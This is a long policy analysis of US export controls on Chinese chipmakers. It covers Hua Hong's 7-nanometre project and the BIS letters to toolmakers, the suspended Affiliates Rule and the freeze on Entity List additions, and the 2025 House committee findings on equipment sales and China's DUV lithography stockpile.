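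BIS also did not choose between CXMT and YMTC at random. American Affairs cited CXMT's importance to Japanese toolmakers and its steps to comply with the end-use controls as likely reasons it escaped the December 2024 listings. If CXMT gave up some purchases to stay off the list, it was never unrestricted, and comparing it with YMTC would understate the effect of controls.

The staff withdrawals are more informative. American toolmakers pulled their American staff out of both YMTC and CXMT in October 2022, but they must have kept or resumed some work at CXMT, because they withdrew from it again in 2025. CXMT could dispute its half-pitch, but the number of layers in YMTC's chips is easy to verify, so YMTC would have faced most of the same restrictions even if it had not been listed.

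A listing in 2022 might therefore have hurt CXMT more than it hurt YMTC, because it would have made the dispute over half-pitch irrelevant. A listing today would add less, because BIS has since tightened the definition of advanced DRAM.

### Hua Hong's 7-nanometre project

Hua Hong has long specialised in older chips, and that business is still growing. Li (2026) reported in June, in *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process*, that the group's listed arm, Hua Hong Semiconductor, had a 40-nanometre process in stable mass production and was expanding a factory in Wuxi. The group's Huali business runs a more advanced plant in Shanghai, Fab 6, which makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, according to the company's website.

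Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips (*China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, Dawn, 2026). The report relied on anonymous sources, with fewer supporting the more specific claims. Four people described the 7-nanometre process, and three said Huawei had collaborated on it. Two said Huali planned to process a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Only one said Biren, an AI chip designer on the Entity List, was using the line to make test chips.

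Development had begun in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Reuters could not establish how Huali acquired the technology, what share of its chips worked or which major companies supplied the equipment. The Standard, citing other sources, reported that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

Nikkei's sources put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, according to TrendForce. If that is a monthly figure, 3,000 wafers a month from Huali would increase it by at least 15 percent. The same sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years, with Hua Hong among the companies adding capacity. Huali's 3,000 is tiny next to the 1.3 million wafers a month that heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) gives for TSMC,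 but that total includes older generations, so the comparison with China's own output is more useful.

With 80 large dies on each wafer and a 30 percent yield, the assumptions used earlier for SMIC, Huali's 3,000 wafers a month would produce 864,000 good dies a year, enough for 432,000 Ascend processors with two dies each. At a 10 percent yield, which is plausible for a new line, Huali could supply enough dies for 144,000 processors, though Huawei would still need memory for them.

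### The letters to toolmakers

At least a handful of equipment companies received the April letters, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among them. Officials believed the two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and one known as 8a, might make China's most sophisticated chips. The 8a plant was apparently still under construction.

The end-use control depends on what the exporter knows, but Huali advertised Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometre plant, and a factory under construction is not yet producing any chips. In its letters, BIS told suppliers directly that they could not ship to the two plants, so they did not have to work out what the plants were for.

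These "is-informed" letters rarely become public, but a February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials describes one concerning SMIC in unusual detail. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), export rules allow BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular shipment if there is an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. BIS sent Applied Materials such a letter on 25 September 2020, covering certain goods bound for SMIC, including ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The restriction took effect 12 weeks before BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

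Applied Materials had been preparing for restrictions since the spring. It planned to build its implanters partly in Massachusetts, finish them in South Korea and ship them from there. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean operation. The company also applied for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but feared that delays or refusals would send SMIC to foreign competitors.

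The finished equipment still needed a US licence. BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, involving $126 million of equipment. Only one was from the period when the letter applied but the listing did not. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the rules applied. It paid a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment and the second-largest BIS has ever imposed.

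The case shows that a letter can take effect quickly, but also that a determined supplier can easily keep shipping. BIS imposed the penalty more than three years after the last attempted shipment, and by then SMIC had received most of the machines. The size of the fine may make companies more cautious about the Hua Hong letters.

### What secrecy gains and costs

A private letter gives buyers little time to stock up. By contrast, when BIS announced its HBM controls in December 2024, it gave suppliers a month's grace, and Rhodium Group expected a "furious rush" of purchases. But secrecy has limits. Applied Materials made its last unlicensed shipment from Massachusetts to SMIC four days before the letter arrived, and Reuters revealed the Hua Hong letters within about a week.

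Letters also let officials restrict a single plant without publicly accusing the whole company. This may have been useful in April, when President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. But Hua Hong has no published explanation to dispute, whereas a company on the Entity List can read the stated grounds and ask BIS to be removed.

Letters can also be unfair to suppliers, because they bind only the companies that receive them. An American toolmaker without a letter could keep selling to the same plant unless another rule applied. BIS fixed this problem by turning its 2022 letters into general rules, but it has not always done so under the Trump administration. In late April, it was still unclear whether other American companies had received letters, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for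 Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

Foreign suppliers are a bigger gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters "overdue and welcome", but said they would have no effect unless they covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The Applied Materials case shows why this is difficult. The company shipped each implanter's outer enclosure and wafer-handling section from Singapore. These parts were made in Asia and fell outside US jurisdiction, even though nobody could safely run the machine without them.

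FDD pointed to ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose governments still let them sell to Chinese factories and service machines there. It wanted Washington to press the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls, and to raise the possibility of using the Foreign Direct Product Rule if they refused. That could stop foreign companies from replacing American ones at Hua Hong, but it would strain relations with the two countries more than a private letter would.

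### Hua Hong since April

The letters have not visibly hurt Hua Hong's ordinary business. Its listed arm reported record revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and a 147.1 percent rise in profit (Li 2026, *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*). These results are a poor test of the letters, because the letters targeted two advanced plants and a chip shortage had raised prices. By late November there were no reports that Huali had begun making 7-nanometre chips in volume, but its target for doing so was the end of the year.

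In September, Hua Hong's publicly traded subsidiary completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali Microelectronics, according to Chen (2026) in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. The deal makes the subsidiary a larger foundry business, and adding the whole company to the Entity List would now disrupt more ordinary chip production. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that Hua Hong and SMIC set up a joint materials platform in May to reduce their reliance on the United States.

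China was also looking for South Korean partners to get around the restrictions, according to DIGITIMES's *US targets Hua Hong's 7nm nodes while China targets South Korean partners*. A footnote 5 designation would let BIS claim jurisdiction over many Korean-made tools going to Hua Hong, which a letter to an American company does not do.

The cost to American toolmakers is hard to see in their accounts. One of Reuters' sources warned that they and other suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. Lam Research (2026) still earned 26 percent of its revenue in China in the quarter that ended in June, two months after the letters. That figure covers all its Chinese customers, so higher sales to others could have hidden lost sales to Hua Hong.

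### When to restrict a factory

BIS can act while a company is still planning an advanced factory, when the evidence is weak, or it can wait for proof and risk finding the tools already installed. The choice depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the factory really is heading for advanced production, the benefit *B* of stopping it if so, and the cost *C* of restricting it if not. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or:

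*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit is three times the cost, BIS should act once it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the factory will make advanced chips. If it waits until enough tools have arrived to remove two-thirds of the benefit, it needs to be more than 50 percent sure. Because the required certainty rises as BIS waits, it may never have enough evidence to act, even as the evidence improves.

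Chinese factories have used such delays to buy better equipment. The average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, according to Rhodium Group, while ASML's global average price for non-EUV machines rose by about 20 percent. Most of the difference came from purchases of more advanced models. The surge peaked in the second half of 2023, as new Dutch and Japanese controls took effect.

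Acting early can also take sales from American companies and disrupt the supply of ordinary chips if officials are wrong about a factory. Applied Materials, which earned $2.1 billion in China in the three months to 26 April 2026, warned investors that foreign and Chinese competitors could displace it because of licence requirements. Other makers of older chips may also switch suppliers because they fear being restricted next.

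BIS acted late against YMTC, which was already making 128-layer chips when the rules came in. It acted earlier with Hua Hong, but development at Fab 6 had been under way since the previous year, and many of the plant's 28-nanometre tools can also be used for 7-nanometre chips. Stopping new shipments there would mainly limit expansion and the supply of parts. The letters could matter more at 8a, which may still need most of its equipment, although officials have the least evidence of what a factory will make before it opens.

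## The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce that held up new listings

Until September 2025, a Chinese company on the Entity List could set up a subsidiary, and American suppliers could usually sell to it as though it had no listed owner. BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule. China responded with controls on rare earths, and about six weeks after issuing the rule, BIS suspended it as part of a trade truce. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. During the truce, BIS has also left CXMT and more than 100 other firms off the Entity List, although an interagency committee had approved adding them.

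### Why subsidiaries escaped

The old standard depended on whether two businesses were "legally distinct", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains. A branch is part of the company that runs it, so a listing covered branches in the same country. A subsidiary is a separate company, so BIS had to list it by name. Most listings did not cover branches abroad. If a listed Chinese company had a sales office in Malaysia, an American supplier could sell to that office unless the supplier had information that the goods would go to the listed company in China.

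BIS worried that listed companies could create new firms to deceive suppliers, and it had to keep publishing new rules to catch up. Registering a company is quick, but BIS needs evidence, a committee vote and a published notice to list one.

The gap was narrower for factories making advanced-node chips, because the end-use control already covered them. Subsidiaries that made older chips or only traded in equipment had much more freedom.

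### Adding up the stakes

The Affiliates Rule applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms own at least 50 percent. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions, reasoning that exporters already knew how to apply it.

Stakes held by different listed firms are added together. In BIS's own example, Company A needs a licence for everything under US jurisdiction and faces a presumption of denial. Company B needs one for a narrower range of goods and gets case-by-case review. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so C is restricted too. C is subject to A's terms because they are stricter, and would be even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent.

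If B sells 1 percent of C to an unlisted investor, listed firms own 49 percent of C and the restrictions no longer apply automatically. Suppliers must still treat the large minority stake as a red flag and look into C more closely, but they can then sell to it on the same terms as to any other unlisted company.

Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If C is restricted and owns half of Company D, then D is restricted too, even though A and B together hold an indirect interest of only 25 percent in it. This is because BIS counts C as a restricted owner and does not multiply the percentages. If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, both C and D would therefore be freed from the restrictions.

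| Ownership | Share with restricted owners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A has 35 percent of C, B has 15 percent | 50 percent | Restricted, on A's terms |
| A has 35 percent of C, B has 14 percent | 49 percent | No automatic restriction; red flag |
| C, itself restricted, has 50 percent of D | 50 percent | Restricted, on A's terms |
| A has a share of C that the supplier cannot determine | Unknown | Supplier needs a licence or an exception |

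The Affiliates Rule, unlike the end-use control, makes suppliers liable even if they did not know who owned the buyer. Suppliers also can no longer rely on a complete list of restricted companies. BIS acknowledged that checking ownership would take more time and money, especially when the buyer is a private company that publishes little about its shareholders.

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year worldwide. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a CSIS analysis (Koren and Spicher, 2026), cites an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. That is at most one application a year for every 80 companies. Suppliers may stop selling to a buyer when they expect BIS to refuse a licence, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the rule's effect.

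### Firms linked to Huawei and SMIC

An unlisted company would come under the rule if Huawei or SMIC owned at least half of it, and would be subject to its parent's terms, including any footnote. A new SMIC subsidiary would therefore face stricter rules than SMIC's older factories in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin, which have looser entries of their own, unless the parent company's footnote 5 overrides those entries.

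A footnote's controls can also spread through a minority stake. In another of BIS's examples, a company with footnote 1 owns only 15 percent of a firm and a second listed company owns 35 percent, so the footnote 1 controls on foreign-made goods apply to the whole firm. Huawei has footnote 1, so a joint venture in which it held 15 percent could face the same controls if other listed firms owned another 35 percent.

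The rule is much weaker against control without ownership. If an unlisted government fund owns one of Huawei's partner factories, Huawei can send the factory engineers, designs and orders without owning any shares in it. SMIC could likewise run a factory of which it owns 45 percent and a state fund owns 55 percent. Shared directors and other signs of control count only as red flags.

The rule would probably not cover Honor, because Huawei sold the business in 2020. It would have covered Sophgo, which obtained TSMC dies for Huawei, only if listed firms owned at least half of it. Huali's reported work with Huawei on 7-nanometre chips would not bring it under the rule either, because that is a collaboration and not an ownership stake. A subsidiary's listing also does not extend to its parent. If an unlisted state-owned group has a listed factory and an unlisted one next door, the rule covers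 neither the group nor the unlisted factory.

BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would cover more joint ventures, but it would still miss any company with no listed shareholder. The interagency committee can list such a company by name if it has evidence of a security risk, so the Affiliates Rule reduces the need for new listings but does not eliminate it.

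### Rare earths and the suspension

BIS presented the rule as a way to close loopholes. China responded in October 2025 by expanding its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, among other uses. Beijing had introduced controls on some rare earths that April, and in October it greatly widened them and added certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. The newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says the new controls covered five more elements and, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States has long claimed similar control over foreign-made chips.

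Koren and Spicher describe China's response as retaliation for the Affiliates Rule. The timing supports this, but Beijing had already begun restricting rare earths for other reasons in April, five months before the rule.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their measures. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025. The Federal Register (2025) notice set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

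The rule did not return, because the day before, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. China announced matching extensions the same day. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that these also covered a 24 percent tariff on American goods and restrictions on 27 American companies.

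China separately extended its suspension of a 2024 measure that in principle bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
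| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths since April 2025 | In force |

The Chinese controls still in force cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China therefore kept some of its leverage throughout the truce, while the US suspended the entire Affiliates Rule.

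Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that a two-month extension would give both sides "more time" to negotiate on economic matters. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Unless BIS extends the stay again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January.

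### More than 100 firms kept off the list

The truce appears to have held up ordinary listings as well. Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published on 16 June 2026, first reported the approved but unpublished listings, including those of DeepSeek and CXMT. One source said that at least 75 of the Chinese companies whose listings awaited publication worked on advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models.

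Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the delay, but said it used many enforcement tools, including the Entity List, every day.

Koren and Spicher confirm the freeze from public records. BIS added firms to the list every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, but it made none.

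Public records cannot confirm why new listings stopped. Fear of offending China would explain why BIS held back Chinese names, but the freeze covered every country, and BIS had previously used the list against networks supplying Russia and Iran. Reuters also reported that BIS was failing to issue new rules more generally. When BIS resumed listings in November 2026, it chose seven firms in Southeast Asia, which fits the reported reluctance to name companies in China.

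The committee's targets included Chinese companies that had supplied parts for Russian drones found in Poland. One of Reuters' sources thought it more important to list little-known firms like these than CXMT, because American suppliers already know about CXMT but may not realise what the lesser-known firms do.

Frequent additions also help BIS keep up with companies that change their identities. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company kept changing its name, so BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the work to whack-a-mole and told Reuters that the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

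The two suspensions make each other worse. Without the Affiliates Rule, BIS has to list subsidiaries individually, but it has stopped listing Chinese companies. Even if the rule returns in January, it will not cover CXMT's subsidiaries based on CXMT's ownership unless CXMT itself is listed.

### Beijing's objections and the June countermeasures

China's government denies that the Entity List is a legitimate security measure. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). An expert quoted in the same state newspaper called the reported freeze a "positive signal". Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts had urged Washington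 in November to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

On 8 June the Pentagon added more than 60 companies to its 1260H list, according to TechInsights. Two weeks later China put ten American companies on its export control list, banning the sale of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to them from China. The ten include the drone maker Red Cat and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports that China also barred 46 American firms from government procurement.

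China based the export ban on its export control law and its regulations on dual-use goods. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's official reasons as national security and non-proliferation, but also reports that a spokesperson said the measure followed the Pentagon's "wrongful act". The ban forbids people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies. Beijing used a security law to respond to a political dispute and applied it abroad, which weakens its complaint that Washington abuses export controls.

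### Using listings to bargain

Critics accuse the administration of trading security for commercial gain. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the freeze showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical security tool. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer was mainly pressing for votes on bills about AI chips and chipmaking tools, but his charge fits the Affiliates Rule well. BIS suspended the rule after a summit, and the suspension now ends on the same day as China's own suspension.

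White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". BIS restricted sales to Hua Hong, fined Applied Materials and wrote new rules for AI chips during the truce, but it went more than a year without adding anyone to the Entity List.

If Beijing believes that its rare-earth controls got the Affiliates Rule suspended, it has a reason to threaten them again when BIS next proposes something it dislikes. Delaying listings for trade reasons also damages their credibility. BIS must base each listing on "specific and articulable facts" about a security risk, and such delays make it easier for Beijing to call the process political.

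The case for restraint is that the United States depends on Chinese materials. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift. Missile makers and chipmaking firms need them, so a cut-off would harm American security as well as trade. China's October controls also covered foreign-made products, so American companies could not necessarily avoid them by buying from other countries. On this view, Washington should avoid a confrontation until it has other suppliers.

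Waiting makes sense only if each month of delay reduces the harm China could do by more than it increases the harm from leaving firms unlisted. Two months is too short to build a rare-earth refinery. Repeated extensions might provide enough time, but unlisted firms can keep installing tools while the US waits.

Beijing's behaviour during the truce gives some evidence of how much US restraint the truce requires. After the Pentagon expanded its list in June, China punished particular American companies but left its wider rare-earth controls suspended. BIS's new AI chip rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the truce, but five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban.

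Washington can therefore impose some new restrictions without ending the truce. Listing 100 firms at once would be more provocative, and China announced its broadest rare-earth controls soon after a US rule that affected thousands of Chinese companies. If the scale of US action matters, BIS could publish the approved names in small groups, starting with the suppliers that American companies are least likely to recognise.

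The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The administration can therefore offer Beijing a delayed listing more easily than a removal, which gives it a reason to hold names back if it wants to use them in bargaining. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set AI export policy through legislation, which would leave the administration with less to offer.

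## Listing firms or banning tools: the 2025 congressional inquiry into equipment sales

A countrywide ban on a type of machine doesn't depend on BIS identifying and publicly naming individual firms, which it largely stopped doing during the truce. In October 2025, after studying what five large toolmakers had sold to China, a bipartisan House committee called for many more countrywide bans as well as longer lists of restricted firms.

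### What the committee collected

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future* on 7 October 2025, after 11 months of work. The committee obtained sales records from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The five companies had combined revenue of $97.5 billion in 2024, or 83 percent of the world market as measured by SEMI, the industry's trade association. Lam was slow to help, and in February 2025 the committee's leaders publicly criticised it for not disclosing its sales to China (*Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025).

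The records identify individual customers, which the toolmakers' public accounts generally do not. Because the records remain confidential, outsiders cannot check most of the customer figures. The companies' fiscal years also cover different months, and Applied Materials used a narrower list of restricted customers than the others.

The committee called a Chinese company "restricted" if it was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's 1260H list or a Treasury list that limits American investment, so a sale to a "restricted" company did not necessarily need a licence. The committee did not look for illegal sales or allege any. All five toolmakers told the committee they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

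### Who bought $38 billion of equipment

The five toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose by 56 percent over the same period, to 39 percent. The 2022 figures below are calculated from those growth rates.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | $23 billion | $38 billion |
| Sales elsewhere | $69 billion | $59 billion |
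| China's share | 25 percent | 39 percent |

Some of the toolmakers replied that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so the companies made up the loss by filling orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. The fall of about $9 billion in sales outside China supports this. The toolmakers' account explains how they could deliver so much to China, but not why Chinese factories had ordered so much. Fortune (2025) points to stockpiling by chipmakers that expected tougher rules.

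Five restricted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker: SMIC's Beijing business, YMTC and three firms the committee linked to Huawei (Swaysure, Pensun and SiEn). BIS listed those three only in December 2024, so most of the sales to them came before they were restricted. CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers. Its sister company in Beijing, Changxin Jidian, which was on none of the lists, bought from all five.

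Foreign toolmakers sold much more than American ones to companies that were already restricted at the time of sale. In 2024 these sales were $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron, compared with $786 million for the three American companies together. The American total had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, while the foreign total had more than tripled. A footnote instead gives a 16 percent rise for the American companies, but the fall is more likely to be right because the committee also found that these sales had dropped from 3.4 to 1.5 percent of the American companies' worldwide revenue.

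The committee also obtained licensing data from two toolmakers, which filed 262 applications between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned without action. This is evidence that BIS administered one listing leniently, but it doesn't show that a strict listing would fail.

### Lam Research's new customers

Lam's Chinese revenue is the best evidence that lists lag behind the industry. Companies that were already restricted provided 29 percent of it in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies that would be restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent.

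Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second gives Lam's sales to companies that were not yet restricted but soon would be. Those sales rose from 10 to 52 percent of its Chinese revenue, or from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee suggested that Lam had redirected sales to "substitute" companies that were taking over the work of the restricted ones.

That may be true of Huawei's partner factories. But the Pentagon put CXMT on its list in January 2025, so any tools that Lam sold CXMT in 2024 would also count towards the increase, even though CXMT was expanding its own memory business and not acting as a proxy for another company. The committee did not publish a breakdown by customer. The figures show that these companies had bought several billion dollars' worth of equipment before the government restricted them.

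### The committee's recommendations

The committee concluded that export controls must apply to all of China to be effective. Its nine recommendations included proposals to:

- ban sales to China of every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, along with node-agnostic tools that BIS already restricts for certain factories;
- add CXMT to the Entity List, and make logic chipmakers eligible for listing at 45 nanometres and below instead of 16/14;
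- make toolmakers sell only to final users, inspect their factories and fit some machines with location trackers;
- forbid any factory in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones;
- restrict the parts that Chinese companies need to build their own tools.

It also wanted closer coordination with allies, more money and staff for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers and support for American and allied toolmakers.

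Existing countrywide controls use detailed technical limits, so a toolmaker can sometimes design a machine that falls just outside them. A limit based on wafer size would be much harder to get around, because nearly all advanced factories use 300-millimetre wafers and have little use for a machine built for smaller ones. Exporters would also no longer have to judge what a factory makes or who controls it.

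The fourth proposal could be stricter in practice than it looks. Beijing's own rules push chipmakers towards domestic equipment, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes their enforcement as quite strict. A Chinese factory making older chips could not easily satisfy both governments, so it would probably lose access even to American tools that were not banned.

### McGuire's case against relying on lists

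Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, endorsed all nine recommendations when he testified to a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argued that lists of firms could not keep up with China's rapid factory construction and complicated corporate structures. He still wanted BIS to list every affiliate of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Huawei, but considered a countrywide ban the only reliable way to close the gaps.

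His testimony included examples of companies that BIS had missed. SMIC described its new factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre plants, but McGuire said there was evidence that they were working on more advanced chips. He called GTX Semiconductor a front company created to get around the restrictions on ICRD, a listed research centre. He also wrote that listing CXMT's factories would make the existing controls on them easier to enforce.

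One of McGuire's examples was Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, which he warned was developing a 7-nanometre process. Reuters reported the same thing four months later, and BIS sent its letters to toolmakers in April 2026. A countrywide ban would have stopped American sales to Huali without anyone having to discover the project. But McGuire had publicly named the company five months before BIS acted, so faster decisions might have solved much of the problem in this case without restricting factories that had no such plans.

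McGuire also overstated one of the committee's findings. He said that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies had more than tripled while their total Chinese revenue grew by only 50 percent. The committee had found that restricted companies' *share* of that revenue grew by 50 percent. If sales to these companies more than tripled while their share grew by 50 percent, total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled. Sales to restricted companies therefore grew faster than sales to other Chinese customers, but much of the increase came from a general rise in sales to China.

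### What a countrywide ban would cost

Factories use 300-millimetre wafers for most chips at 90 nanometres and below, including chips for cars, appliances and industrial machinery. A ban would therefore affect far more than AI chips. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that a ban would affect a significant amount of older-generation production, and suggested letting suppliers keep servicing existing factories that pose no major security risk.

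McGuire saw the effect on older chips as an advantage. He cited a projection that China's share of mature chips (28 nanometres and above) would rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. Almost 60 percent of the mature-chip factories that started production between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Stopping this growth would reduce the risk that other countries come to depend on Chinese chips. It would also remove much of the world's planned new capacity, and buyers would pay more until factories elsewhere replaced it. Firm-specific controls avoid most of this cost because unlisted Chinese chipmakers can keep buying equipment.

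The other cost falls on toolmakers. If they spend 15 percent of their revenue on research, $38 billion of Chinese sales pays for $5.7 billion of research a year. A ban on 300-millimetre tools would not eliminate all those sales, and some of the demand would move to other countries. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that year that the location of the factories "doesn't matter that much" to his company.

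The committee treated these remarks as an admission that toolmakers did not need China. The remarks are weaker evidence now than in 2022, because China accounted for about 25 percent of the five companies' revenue then. Some Chinese factories also exist because the state subsidises them or wants independence from foreign chips, and no one else would necessarily build them.

Toolmakers depend on China to varying degrees, and recent figures suggest that their dependence has fallen from its peak. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that in 2024 China provided up to 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's sales at 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. The two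 ASML figures for 2024 may differ because one includes servicing and the other counts only machines. ASML had expected China to account for "a bit over 25%" of its machine sales in 2025, so Chinese demand seems to have fallen more slowly than the company forecast. China's share of Lam's sales had fallen to 26 percent by mid-2026.

A ban would be less worthwhile if only the United States adopted it. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted companies while American sales fell, and under a wider American ban they could do the same across the whole Chinese market. The committee wanted Washington to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule if the Dutch and Japanese governments did not agree to match American controls.

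### The lithography stockpile

Chinese chipmakers have spent several years preparing for a ban on DUV machines. The committee calculated what share of the lithography machines ASML sold each year went to China.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| Dry lithography, for less demanding layers | 36 percent | 52 percent | 64 percent |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29 percent | 44 percent | 59 percent |

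McGuire put the 2024 immersion purchases at 90 machines, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The older model can also print 7-nanometre chips, but it needed a licence only if it was going to certain advanced factories. ASML told the committee that using its immersion machines to make 3- to 5-nanometre chips would probably produce "economically unjustifiable" yields, but it did not say the same about 7-nanometre chips.

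*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) cites an estimate that China has acquired 343 immersion machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre processors. The estimate probably comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, whose September 2026 analysis found that China had bought hundreds of ASML systems. Since China bought 90 in 2024 alone, the total must include many machines already in use.

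As a rough estimate, if an immersion machine can make 50,000 wafer exposures a month and each 7-nanometre wafer needs 40, one machine could support 1,250 finished wafers a month. China reportedly wants to make 100,000 relatively advanced wafers a month within a year or two, which would take 80 machines, or less than a third of the 270 it already has. Many of the others are presumably used for memory and older chips. Still, a ban on new immersion machines would do little to stop China from reaching that target if its factories could redirect their existing machines and keep them running.

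In September 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese memory makers had a three-year buffer of lithography machines. The claim comes from the Financial Times. According to a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), CXMT and YMTC had bought enough DUV machines from ASML to cover their next three years of expansion. The claim covers only those two companies and that kind of equipment, so it is not evidence that SMIC has three years of machines in storage or that any company has a three-year supply of spare parts.

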